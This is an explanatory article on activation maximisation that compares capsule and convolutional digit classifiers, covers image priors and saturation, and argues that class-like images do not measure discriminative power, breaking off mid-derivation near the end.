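# Comparing capsule and convolutional network features by activation maximisation, and what the images show about discriminative power

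## Capsule networks, convolutional networks and the digit task

Activation maximisation examines a trained neural network by searching for an input image that makes a chosen part of the network respond as strongly as possible. In *Examining the Benefits of Capsule Neural Networks*, Punjabi, Schmid and Katsaggelos (2020) applied it to a capsule network and a convolutional network, each of which classifies handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy. The method produced clear images of a "6" from the capsule network and vague loops from the convolutional network. It is unclear what this difference implies, particularly about how well each network tells one digit from another.

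The digits come from MNIST, which researchers have used as a first test for image classifiers since the 1990s. It has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each a 28 × 28 grid of grey pixels, or 784 numbers. A classifier takes these numbers and returns a label from 0 to 9. Good networks have long had close to perfect accuracy on this task. An error rate of 0.3% means 30 misclassified test images, and a difference of 0.1 percentage points between two networks means ten more errors for the worse one.

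### How a convolutional network classifies a digit

A convolutional network begins with small filters called kernels. A 5 × 5 kernel is a grid of 25 weights. The network lays it over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it, adds up the products and writes the sum into a new grid. Then it moves the kernel along and repeats this. The size of the move is called the stride. With a stride of 1, the kernel visits every position. A stride of 2 skips every other position, which roughly halves the width and height of the new grid. A kernel with positive weights down its middle column and negative ones on either side gives large sums wherever the image has an upright stroke.

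A kernel uses the same weights at every position, so if it detects a stroke in one corner, it detects the same stroke in the others. Khoulqi and El Ouazzani (2025), in *Advancing Medical Decision-Making with AI*, write that this weight sharing and the small reach of each kernel separate convolutional networks from older feed-forward ones. A layer usually has dozens or hundreds of kernels, and a non-linearity called ReLU replaces every negative sum with zero before the result goes to the next layer. Many networks also pool, keeping only the largest value (or the mean) in each small neighbourhood of a grid. Pooling makes the output less sensitive to the exact position of a stroke, but it also discards that position.

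After the convolutions come one or more fully connected layers, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. The last of these produces ten numbers, one score per digit. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. The ten probabilities add up to one and depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A class can therefore gain probability because its own logit rose or because the other nine fell.

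The weights start out random and are adjusted by gradient descent. For each training image, the program computes a loss, a number that is large when the output is bad. With softmax, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct digit. It is about 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. The program then computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with new batches of images many thousands of times. The loss falls whenever the correct digit's logit rises relative to the others, so nothing in the procedure favours a network that represents a whole "6" over one that relies on a fragment of it.

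### The capsule network of 2017

In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) replaced the single numbers in the upper part of a convolutional network with vectors. A capsule is a group of units that outputs a vector. The vector's length indicates that something is present, and its direction describes how it appears, such as the slant or thickness of a stroke. They made this change partly because they were dissatisfied with pooling, which discards the positional information needed to check whether a loop and a tail are correctly placed relative to each other to form a "6". Punjabi and colleagues used the same architecture in 2020, so its details bear on all their findings.

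The network starts with an ordinary convolutional layer of 256 kernels, each 9 × 9 with a stride of 1, followed by ReLU. On a 28 × 28 image this gives 256 grids of 20 × 20. A second convolutional layer, also with 256 channels and 9 × 9 kernels but with a stride of 2, reduces the grids to 6 × 6. The network divides these channels into 32 groups of eight, so each position in each group holds an 8-dimensional vector. These vectors are the primary capsules, and there are 32 × 6 × 6 = 1,152 of them.

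Each vector then passes through the squash function, which leaves its direction alone and brings its length between 0 and 1:

$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{\|\mathbf{s}\|^2}{1+\|\mathbf{s}\|^2}\,\frac{\mathbf{s}}{\|\mathbf{s}\|}$$

A vector of length 0.1 comes out with length 0.01, one of length 1 with 0.5, and one of length 10 with 0.99. The curve is flat at both ends, so a small change in the length of a very short or very long vector barely changes the output length. Not all later papers use this formula. *Multi-Scale Fruit Capsules* (2026) prints it with the length where the 2017 version has the squared length, so a vector of length 3 would come out with length 0.75 instead of 0.9.

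The network has ten class capsules above the primary capsules, one per digit, each with 16 dimensions. Every primary capsule contributes to every class capsule through a separate matrix. Multiplying the 8-dimensional output $\mathbf{u}_i$ of primary capsule $i$ by the matrix $\mathbf{W}_{ij}$ gives a 16-dimensional prediction vector $\hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i}$, which can be read as an estimate, from one fragment of the image, of what the capsule for digit $j$ should contain. With 1,152 primary capsules and ten classes, each image produces 11,520 prediction vectors.

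Dynamic routing decides how much each guess counts. For every pair of a primary capsule $i$ and a class capsule $j$ the network keeps a number $b_{ij}$, which starts at zero, and it repeats four operations:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{e^{b_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{b_{ik}}}, \qquad \mathbf{s}_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\,\hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i}, \qquad \mathbf{v}_j = \mathrm{squash}(\mathbf{s}_j), \qquad b_{ij} \leftarrow b_{ij} + \hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i}\cdot\mathbf{v}_j$$

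The coupling coefficients $c_{ij}$ of one primary capsule add up to one across the ten digits, so at the start each digit gets a tenth. The network forms the weighted sum of the guesses for each digit, squashes it, and compares the result with each individual guess by taking their scalar product. Where the two point the same way, the product is large and the coupling grows. Suppose that a primary capsule's guess for "6" has a scalar product of 1 with the class capsule each time, and its guesses for the other nine digits have a product of 0. Its coupling to "6" then goes from 0.10 to 0.23 to 0.45 over three rounds, and its coupling to each of the others shrinks accordingly. (Sabour and colleagues call the $b_{ij}$ logits as well, since they feed a softmax, but they are not class scores.)

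Sabour's doctoral thesis, *Object Learning and Robust 3D Reconstruction* (2025), describes the procedure as a search for clusters, in which predictions from parts of the same object group together and the rest count as outliers. Gradient descent trains the matrices and kernels, but the network recomputes the couplings for every image, during both training and testing. The 2017 paper uses three rounds because the couplings hardly changed by the fifth and more rounds tended to overfit the training data.

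The longest of the ten class capsules gives the answer. Since the lengths do not have to add up to one, softmax and cross-entropy do not apply directly, and the network trains on a margin loss instead:

$$L_k = T_k \max(0,\, 0.9-\|\mathbf{v}_k\|)^2 + 0.5\,(1-T_k)\max(0,\, \|\mathbf{v}_k\|-0.1)^2$$

$T_k$ is 1 if digit $k$ is in the image and 0 otherwise, and the total loss is the sum over the ten digits. The correct capsule should have a length of at least 0.9, and every other capsule should have a length of at most 0.1. The factor of 0.5 on absent digits keeps early training from shrinking all ten vectors at once. A correct capsule of length 0.7 adds 0.04 to the loss, and a wrong capsule of length 0.3 adds 0.02. Once all ten lengths meet their thresholds, the loss is exactly zero. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so it continues to push the logits apart however well the network already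 classifies.

### The reconstruction network

During training, a decoder called the reconstruction network also redraws the input image from the class capsules. The training program first sets nine of the ten capsules to zero, leaving only the one for the correct digit. The decoder therefore receives 16 numbers, whose position identifies the digit. Three fully connected layers of 512, 1,024 and 784 units turn this input into pixel values. The squared differences from the original pixels are summed, multiplied by 0.0005 and added to the margin loss.

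Punjabi and colleagues describe the masking as passing the largest capsule to the decoder, which is the same capsule as in the 2017 paper whenever the network classifies correctly. They also describe the error as a mean squared error, whereas the 2017 paper uses a sum. This affects how small the weight is, because over 784 pixels, 0.0005 times the sum equals 0.39 times the mean.

The factor is there to keep redrawing from dominating classification, and at the start of training it does. If the squared error per pixel averages 0.01, the reconstruction term comes to about 0.004, a tenth of what a correct capsule of length 0.7 costs. But the balance shifts later on. When an image already satisfies all the margins, its margin loss has no slope left, and the reconstruction term is the only thing that still moves the weights on its account. The correction passes back from the decoder through the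 surviving capsule and the matrices into both convolutional layers, so it can alter every feature that the classifier uses, even though the decoder itself takes no part in the decision. One can delete it after training and every test image will get the same label as before. (In both papers, networks with routing that trained with it made about a tenth of a percentage point fewer errors.)

Sabour and colleagues also used the decoder to examine what the 16 dimensions encode. They changed one dimension at a time in small steps between −0.25 and 0.25 and had the decoder draw the results. One dimension almost always controlled the digit's width, while others controlled stroke thickness or skew. Some controlled features specific to one class of digit. For a "6", separate dimensions controlled the length of the upper stroke and the size of the loop. This is decent evidence that the capsule encodes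 these properties, though it is indirect because the images come from a decoder trained to draw digits.

### The convolutional baseline and what separates the two designs

Sabour and colleagues built a plain convolutional network to compare with their capsule network, and Punjabi and colleagues trained one to the same specification. It has three convolutional layers with 256, 256 and 128 channels, all with 5 × 5 kernels and a stride of 1, then fully connected layers of 328 and 192 units, and a ten-way softmax with cross-entropy loss. Before the last layer it uses dropout, which switches off random units during training. In 2017, Sabour and colleagues trained both the capsule and convolutional networks on MNIST digits shifted by up to two pixels, with the same optimiser.

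"Dynamic Routing Between Capsules" (2017) uses a baseline designed for the best MNIST accuracy with an amount of computation close to that of the capsule network. The baseline has far more parameters, 35.4 million against the capsule network's 8.2 million, or 6.8 million without the decoder. Almost all of the surplus is in the first fully connected layer, which has about 33 million weights, compared with about 2.5 million in the three convolutions and fewer than 0.1 million in the last two layers. That layer is so large because the baseline has no pooling layer to shrink the grids before it. The absence of pooling is a little odd, since the paper presents routing as a better alternative to pooling.

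Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) list five major differences between capsule and convolutional networks in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*.

| Component | Capsule network | Ordinary convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Transformation | A separate matrix for each primary capsule and class | No such step |
| Combining the parts | Dynamic routing, recomputed for each image | Fixed weights or an average |
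| Squash function | Applied to whole vectors | Absent; ReLU acts on single numbers |
| Classification loss | Margin loss on capsule lengths | Cross-entropy on softmax probabilities |
| Reconstruction | Decoder redraws the input from the correct class capsule | None |

"Architecture" is a loose word for these differences, since the last two rows concern what the networks trained on, not how their layers connect. The list also omits kernel size, which is 9 × 9 in one network and 5 × 5 in the other. Gu and colleagues found that kernel size alone affects how well a network copes with distorted digits. They also built a network that kept the capsule network's two convolutional layers and followed them with only an average over each grid and a linear layer. After training on digits without such distortions, it correctly classified 94% of slightly rotated, sheared and rescaled digits. Sabour and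 colleagues had reported 79% on that test for their capsule network and 66% for a conventional one, which was therefore a weak baseline.

The same caution applies to any difference between the two networks' images. Reconstruction is the most obvious possible explanation in the table, because only it trains a network to retain what a digit looks like, and the baseline had no equivalent.

### Capsule networks since then

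Capsule networks did not displace convolutional ones. Levi and van der Wilk (2025), in *SynDaCaTE*, write that the field has largely forgotten them in favour of convolutional and attention-based models. According to *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026), attention-based transformers have increasingly replaced convolutional networks for most vision tasks. One reason capsule networks fell behind is the computation they require. Sabour's thesis concedes that iterative routing is computationally demanding and limits their use on larger and more realistic datasets. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, report that the best capsule model of the time reached 60% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, when the best convolutional and transformer models had reached about 90%.

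Two studies also raise doubt about whether the 2017 design assembles parts into wholes, as its inventors hoped. Mitterreiter and colleagues trained 121 variants and found that routing in the middle layers of the deeper ones was nearly the same whatever the image showed. Levi and van der Wilk tested the original network on synthetic images whose parts they knew exactly, and found that a small modern convolutional network learned to classify them from far fewer examples. The two networks did about equally well when given a ready-made encoding of the parts instead of the image. The capsule network's difficulty was therefore in extracting parts from pixels, and its routing gave it no visible advantage in combining those parts into wholes.

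Work on capsules continues on a small scale. Hu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MSPCaps*, dropped the iterative routing and reported better accuracy than earlier capsule networks, still on MNIST and three other sets of small images. Interest in parts and wholes has moved partly to slot attention, which divides an image among a handful of vectors, each meant to represent one object. Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026), in *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies*, added a level for parts to such a model and tested it on photographs in which people had marked the parts of objects. Their two versions located about 2% of the marked parts.

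## How activation maximisation makes an image

Activation maximisation keeps a trained network's weights fixed and changes an image to increase the activation of a chosen unit. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced and named the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, using it on hidden units of networks trained without labels on digits and small patches of photographs. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) then applied it to a convolutional network trained on labelled photographs. Labels tie each output unit to a known class, so the researchers could pick a class and produce an image for it. Punjabi and colleagues' pictures of a "6" are class images of this kind.

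In its usual form the method looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big(a(x) - R(x)\big)$$

where $x$ is a candidate image, $a(x)$ is the activation of the target unit, and $R(x)$ is a penalty that grows as the image becomes harder for a person to read. The penalty is one form of image prior, a term that also covers filters and generators that do the same job.

Something has to hold the image back, because many activations have no upper limit. Take a unit that only computes a weighted sum of the pixels, $a = w \cdot x$. Doubling the brightness of a good image doubles the activation, so no best image exists. Erhan and colleagues dealt with this by fixing the image's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The best image for such a unit is then a scaled copy of its weights. A penalty of $\lambda\|x\|^2$ gives $w/2\lambda$, which is the same picture at a different brightness. Deeper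 units have no such formula, so the program climbs in small steps:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t} - \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

The step sizes $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ set how strongly the activation and the penalty pull on the image.

### One run, from noise to finished image

Suppose the target unit is the logit for "6". The program fills a 28 × 28 grid with random values between 0 and 1 and runs the network on it to get the logit. Backpropagation, which also computes the slopes used in training, then gives the slope of the logit with respect to each of the 784 pixels. The program multiplies each slope by a step size, here 0.5, and adds the result to the pixel, so a pixel with a slope of 0.2 gets brighter by 0.1 and one with a slope of −0.2 gets darker by 0.1. It then runs the network on the altered image and recomputes the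 slopes. They will have changed, because a few brighter pixels along a curve can lift a ReLU unit above zero, and the pixels that feed that unit then start to affect the logit.

The run ends when the activation passes a threshold or stops rising, or after a fixed number of steps. Erhan and colleagues waited for the activation to level off, and rescaled the image after every step to the average norm of the training images. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) ran 1,000 steps for every image. A pixel that hardly affects the target unit has a slope near zero throughout and keeps roughly its starting value, so some of the grain in a finished image may be left over from the random start.

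Punjabi and colleagues clipped every pixel to the range from 0 to 1 at each step and applied a small smoothing filter every hundred steps. Real digits also stay in that range, but Erhan and colleagues got worse images when they tried the same restriction on MNIST. They preferred to let pixels go negative because they wanted the image to show what the unit responds to, whether or not it could be a real digit.

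### Why an unconstrained search gives confident noise

Without an image prior, activation maximisation usually produces static that the network still assigns to the chosen class, because small contributions add up over many pixels. Suppose the "6" logit has a slope of either 0.05 or −0.05 with respect to each of the 784 pixels. Changing every pixel by 0.1 in the direction that raises the logit increases it by 3.9, which multiplies the odds of "6" by about 50 if the other logits stay the same. These changes need not form any shape. Digits consist of smooth strokes, so the training images contain hardly any patterns that change sharply from pixel to pixel, and training does little to constrain how the logits respond to such patterns.

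The network's own layers can make this worse. According to *Feature Visualization* (2017), an illustrated article on the method, each pooling layer and each convolution with a stride above 1 leaves a checkerboard pattern in the slopes, although the article grants that nobody fully understands the noise. (Of the two networks in the 2020 comparison, only the capsule network has such a layer, so this particular cause would make its images noisier.)

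Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, showed how confident a network can be about such images. They used a digit classifier with an error rate of 0.94%. Starting from random grids, they mutated the pixels and kept whichever images got the highest probability for each digit. In fewer than 50 generations, this produced, for every digit, an image of static that the network labelled as that digit with 99.99% confidence. A different encoding, which favours regular patterns, produced images with more strokes. Those labelled "1" tended to have vertical bars, and those labelled "2" a horizontal bar in the lower half, but people still could not recognise them as digits. The search needs only features that distinguish a class from the others, so the images can lack the other features of a typical member.

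### What the image priors do

The simplest prior is the L2 penalty, the $\lambda\|x\|^2$ from above, which penalises bright pixels. Each step shrinks the whole image slightly before adding the new slopes, so a pixel fades unless the slopes keep brightening it. The penalty limits brightness but does not depend on how the pixels are arranged, so a checkerboard and a solid stroke with the same sum of squares receive the same penalty.

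Smoothing acts on the arrangement. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. On a 28 × 28 grid, a checkerboard of zeros and ones scores 1,512, while a solid bar 4 pixels wide and 20 tall scores 48, because only its outline counts. Instead of a penalty, the program can also pass the image through a filter $r$ as it goes:

$$x_{t+1} = r(x_t) + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

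Gaussian blur is a common choice for smoothing. Punjabi and colleagues used a 3 × 3 median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of the nine pixels around it. This removes isolated bright dots. It also erases a line one pixel wide, since only three of the nine values are bright, but leaves a line two pixels wide almost intact. Any smoothing therefore preserves some real features better than others, and blur in particular suppresses sharp edges along with the noise.

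Jitter shifts the image by a random pixel or two before each step, often with a small rotation and rescaling. Shifting a checkerboard of single-pixel squares by one pixel swaps light and dark, so a pattern that raised the activation on one step lowers it on another. A thick stroke mostly overlaps its shifted copy, so it remains in the image. Researchers still use these transformations. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses random rotation, scaling and cropping because the plain search often gave high-frequency artefacts, and *SALVE* (2025) combines random transformations with an L2 penalty and total variation. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies the same techniques to the compressed image code of a diffusion model, an image generator that removes noise in stages.

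As a further technique, Zhu and Cangelosi's program adjusts the strengths of the waves that make up the image (its Fourier components) rather than the pixels directly. It can in principle still produce any image, but it searches in a different way and tends to produce smoother ones.

Learned generators are the strongest prior. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, first trained a network $G$ to turn a code of 4,096 numbers into a realistic photograph. They then searched over codes $h$ instead of pixels:

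$$h^* = \arg\max_h \big(a(G(h)) - R(h)\big)$$

Every step now changes the whole picture coherently, and the search can only reach images the generator can produce. The results look far more natural, but it is hard to tell which parts come from the target network and which from the generator. This is a serious problem when comparing two networks. Hand-made priors may also introduce their own biases, according to *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

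### Choosing the target unit

An image made for a filter in an intermediate layer usually shows a texture or a part of an object. In the digit networks it can show little more than that, because MNIST digits fill a box of up to 20 × 20 pixels, while a filter in the baseline's last convolutional layer depends on a 13 × 13 patch at each position and a primary capsule on a 17 × 17 patch. Producing a picture of a whole class requires maximising an output, which can be a logit, a softmax probability or the length of a class capsule.

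Raising a logit can raise a rival's too. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the field, give the example of the hartebeest and the impala, two antelopes that look alike. An image that maximises the "hartebeest" logit is likely to activate "impala" strongly as well, and in such cases the rival can even end up with the higher score. The same could happen with a "4" and a "9". Suppose both logits stand at 5, the other eight are negligible, and one more stroke would raise "4" by 2 and "9" by 3. A search on the "4" logit adds the stroke. But the probability of "4" would fall from 0.50 to 0.27, so a search on the probability leaves it out. The formula for its slope shows why:

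$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x} = p_i\left(\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x} - \sum_j p_j \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x}\right)$$

Subtracting the sum removes whatever raises the logits in general, giving the most weight to the classes that are currently most probable. This leaves whatever favours class $i$ over the other classes.

Maximising the probability makes the image more selective for its class, but the program can also raise the probability of "6" by lowering the other nine logits without drawing anything like a "6". Simonyan and colleagues maximised the class score for this reason, and when they tried the probability, the images were less distinct. The survey offers another explanation for the poorer images. The factor $p_i$ makes the slope tiny while the class is improbable, so the search may get stuck. Maximising $\log p_i$ removes that factor, and the survey reports good results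 with it. *Feature Visualization* reports that a similar reformulation was no better than raw probabilities, but also that probabilities work well with a strong learned prior. The survey's good results came from a search with such a prior, so the two accounts may well be compatible.

Capsule lengths involve partial competition between classes. Sabour and colleagues designed the margin loss so that two digits in one image could both have long capsules, so an image that lengthens the "6" capsule may also lengthen the "0" capsule. Dynamic routing creates some competition because the ten digits share each primary capsule's coupling. Punjabi and colleagues describe their target in the convolutional network as an element of the class probability vector, which would put it after the softmax. If so, they maximised a quantity with full competition between classes in the convolutional network, but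 only partial competition in the capsule network.

### How capsule length saturates

The squash function also affects the search. If the total input to a class capsule has length $s$, the capsule's output length and the slope of that length are

$$L(s) = \frac{s^2}{1+s^2}, \qquad L'(s) = \frac{2s}{(1+s^2)^2}$$

| Input length $s$ | Capsule length | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
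| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.002 |

The slope peaks near $s = 0.58$, which agrees with the curve in *CapsAcc* (2018), a design for capsule network hardware. By the chain rule, the slope of the capsule length with respect to a pixel is $L'(s)$ times the slope of $s$ with respect to that pixel. Saturation therefore shrinks all 784 slopes by the same factor and leaves the direction of the gradient unchanged. At $s = 3$, where the capsule reaches the 0.9 that the margin loss requires, a step is about eleven times smaller than at the peak, all else being equal. At $s = 10$ it is more than 300 times smaller. The search is also slow when the input vector is very short, as it may be for a noise image. Mitterreiter and colleagues used a modified squash function that responds more to small changes near zero, because stacking several capsule layers requires this sensitivity.

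A capsule's slope shrinks as it saturates, but a penalty on the image is as strong at $s = 10$ as at $s = 1$, so the search settles earlier, on a dimmer or smoother image, than it would if the target were $s$ itself. If the prior is instead a filter applied at every hundredth step, the smaller steps in between add less grain for it to remove. A saturated capsule could therefore yield a cleaner image than a logit, whose slope does not tail off in this way, even if the underlying features were equally noisy. The size of this effect depends on the optimiser. Some optimisers, such as Adam, divide each step by the recent size of the slopes and would cancel most of it.

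Softmax probabilities saturate as well. The slope of $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 at a probability of 0.9 and 0.001 at 0.999. Erhan and colleagues avoided the problem in their networks by maximising each unit's input before the function that squeezed its output between 0 and 1. For a capsule, the equivalent would be to maximise $s$.

Saturation also makes capsule lengths a poor scale for ranking finished images. Lengths of 0.97 and 0.99 are nearly equal, but they correspond to inputs of 5.7 and 10.

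### Matching, real images and saliency maps

Activation maximisation leaves a class capsule free to point in any direction as long as it is long. Activation matching fixes the direction too. The program starts with a target vector $\phi_0$ and looks for an image whose own vector $\phi(x)$ comes close to it:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \big(\ell(\phi(x), \phi_0) + R(x)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ measures the mismatch. If $\phi_0$ is the capsule vector of a particular handwritten "6", all 16 numbers have to agree, and the result closely resembles that "6", including its slant and thickness. Punjabi and colleagues used matching to turn altered capsule vectors into images without the decoder that Sabour and colleagues used. A matched image can look clear because its target came from a real digit, so it cannot be used in place of a maximised one. The choice of prior also affects the image. To show this, *Beyond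 Hierarchical Alignment* (2026), a study that decodes what people saw from recordings of their brain activity, matches the same targets by adjusting pixels directly, fitting an untrained generator and guiding a pretrained diffusion model.

One can also skip the search and pick the real images that excite a unit most. These are always readable and never look like static, but it can be unclear which part of the picture the unit responded to. If a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, the cause could be the bird or the branch. For the digit networks, the ten test images with the highest "6" score would almost certainly all be proper sixes, even if one network relied only on the loop. A synthetic image can separate the loop from the tail, which is the main argument for making one.

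A saliency map is computed from a real image without changing it. Simonyan and colleagues computed the slope of the class score with respect to every pixel in a single backward pass and displayed the sizes of the slopes as a heat map. Activation maximisation uses the same slopes to change the image, and repeats the process. A saliency map shows which pixels of a particular "6" affect its score, whereas activation maximisation produces an image that doesn't depict any particular "6". Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, made similar maps for a convolutional network, but turned to activation maximisation because they could draw few firm conclusions from the maps.

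### Restarts

Gradient ascent finds a peak near its starting point, which may not be the highest. Researchers therefore run the search several times from different random images. Erhan and colleagues used nine restarts per unit and kept the image with the highest activation. To their surprise, most restarts on MNIST produced roughly the same image, with similar activations. When they used 20 × 20 pixel patches of photographs instead of 12 × 12, the restarts no longer produced similar images. In later work on photographs, restarts often produced similar images again. The survey treats this as a shortcoming because a unit may respond to several quite different things, and the restarts may show only one of them.

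The image with the highest activation may not be the clearest one to keep. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, studied a network that predicts activity across the human cortex from video. They searched for still images that would raise the predicted activity of one brain region at a time, with five restarts for each of seven regions. They didn't use a generator, because a face in the result might then have come from the generator. To make each image selective for its region, they subtracted the average activity of the rest of the cortex, but the image for visual area V3 still activated the neighbouring area V4 more strongly than V3 (0.25 against 0.18).

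For the region that responds to faces, all five restarts produced eyes, noses or jaw lines, but the cleanest face did not have the highest activation. Bladon and Bent judged this by eye on a handful of images, so the finding is modest, though other numbers in their study support it. Their optimised image scored 0.34, while a photograph of a real face scored 0.08. A colour version scored almost the same as the grey one but looked worse because of a layer of fine texture.

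They recommend choosing representative images by inspection. This is reasonable for finding out what a region responds to, but it would be a mistake when comparing how readable two networks' images are, because the choice would decide the result. Punjabi and colleagues avoided this by printing the images from all 100 runs for each network, in order of activation.

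## What discriminative power is, and why a class-like image does not measure it

Punjabi and colleagues read the capsule network's clearer images as a sign of richer features. A capsule network trained without its reconstruction network produced noisier images, which they interpreted as a loss of discriminative power. Both conclusions judge what a network can distinguish by how its images look, so the exact meaning of "discriminative power" matters.

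Discriminative power is how well a network, or a single feature in it, separates the classes of a stated task on stated data. The task matters because a feature that responds to closed loops separates zeros from ones almost perfectly but doesn't help separate zeros from sixes. The data matter too. The 2017 capsule network and the convolutional network it was compared with had almost the same accuracy on ordinary digits but differed widely on distorted ones.

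For a whole network, the usual measure is the error rate. A single feature produces a number instead of a label, so one measures how far apart the classes lie on it. With two classes, a common separability index is

$$d' = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{s}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the feature's averages in the two classes and $s$ is its standard deviation within each class. If the values follow a bell curve in both classes, and the classes are equally common, a threshold halfway between the averages classifies 69.1% of cases correctly when $d'$ is 1, 84.1% when it is 2 and 99.7% when it is 5.5.

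The amount of information a feature keeps about the input is different from its discriminative power. A copy of all 784 pixels keeps everything, but classifying from the copy is as hard as classifying from the image. A feature that is 1 for every six and 0 for every other digit keeps at most one bit, yet it separates sixes from the other digits perfectly. Sabour and colleagues found that the class capsules encode slant and stroke thickness, which are necessary for reconstructing a digit but mostly unnecessary for classifying it. So even if clear images did show that capsules keep more information about the digit, that would not mean capsules separate digits better.

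Robustness is how well the separation holds when the input changes, especially under small changes that an adversary has chosen to do the most damage. Class-likeness is how much an activation-maximisation image resembles a typical member of the class to a human viewer.

Bayes' rule relates class-likeness to discriminative power:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_k p(x \mid k)\,p(k)}$$

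Here $p(x \mid y)$ is how common the image $x$ is among members of class $y$, and $p(y \mid x)$ is how probable the class is given the image. A class-like image has a high $p(x \mid y)$. Classification requires only $p(y \mid x)$, for which only the ratios of $p(x \mid y)$ between classes matter. If an image became a million times rarer in all ten classes, the factor would cancel and its most probable label would stay the same.

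### A two-pixel example

Suppose images have only two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and come from two equally common classes, A and B. The mean of A is (0.5, 0) and the mean of B is (−0.5, 0), with brightness measured from a middle grey. The class means therefore differ by (1, 0), and the second pixel on its own gives no information about the class. Within each class, both pixels have a variance of 1 and the two have a correlation of 0.8, as they might if the same uneven lighting fell on both.

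One classifier uses only the first pixel, with weights (1, 0). Its $d'$ is 1 and its accuracy is 69.1%. Another has weights (1, −0.8), so it subtracts most of the shared lighting. Its average scores for the two classes still differ by 1, but the score's variance falls to $1 + 0.64 - 2 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.36$. The standard deviation is 0.6, so $d'$ is 1.67 and the accuracy is 79.8%, the highest any classifier can reach on these data.

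Activation maximisation on a weighted sum returns a scaled copy of the weights. With the image's length limited to 1, the less accurate classifier gives (1, 0) and the more accurate one gives (0.78, −0.62). The less accurate classifier's image matches the difference between the classes exactly, whereas the other image has a dark second pixel, which is no more typical of A than of B. Ranking the classifiers by how class-like their images are would therefore put the less accurate one first.

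The mismatch grows with the correlation. At a correlation of 0.95, the best classifier reaches 94.5% and its image is (0.73, −0.69). With no correlation, (1, 0) is the best classifier and also gives the best-looking image, so class-likeness and accuracy can agree. But we can't tell whether they do without knowing how the pixels vary together, which the image doesn't show.

### Filters and patterns

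*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes this problem for brain recordings. In one example, one channel records a brain signal plus a heartbeat and another records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts one channel from the other, so its weights on the two are equally large. A surgeon who read the weights as a map of the signal's source could cut in the wrong place. In another example, which has the same structure as the two pixels, the best classifier puts twice as much weight on the channel without class information as on the informative one. Its output correlates with the class label at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the informative channel alone and 0.04 for the other.

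They call the weights that extract a signal a filter, and the strengths with which the signal appears in each channel a pattern. For a linear classifier with a single output, multiplying the filter $w$ by the covariance matrix of the data gives the pattern, up to scale:

$$a \propto \Sigma_x w, \qquad \Sigma_x = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix shown is for the two-pixel data, and its 1.25 includes the variance from the class difference. The filter (1, −0.8) gives the pattern (0.61, 0), which points exactly along the class difference. The filter (1, 0) gives the pattern (1.25, 0.8), because that classifier's output still contains the shared lighting, which also appears in the second pixel. The more accurate classifier therefore has the pattern closer in direction to the class difference but the filter further from it, and activation maximisation shows the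 filter.

In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), a later paper from the same group, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues call a feature like the second pixel a suppressor variable, since it improves the prediction without itself being associated with the label. Their formula for the weights in a two-feature example gives the same (0.78, −0.62) at a correlation of 0.8. They suggest that lighting, weather or an object in front of the target could act as suppressors in photographs. They also show that many popular explanation methods, including plain gradients, give importance to suppressors. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) addresses the problem for non-linear models.

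Removing a feature is not enough to determine its role. Without the second pixel, the best possible accuracy falls from 79.8% to 69.1%, even though that pixel alone predicts the class no better than chance. Deep networks have no single covariance matrix that converts an image into a pattern. Haufe and colleagues point to recent methods that extend patterns to non-linear models, but these identify the right features only under stated conditions.

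### Adding the same function to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, found a reason for doubt that does not depend on how the data vary. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, and that number can even vary from image to image. Take any function $g(x)$ and add it to all the logits:

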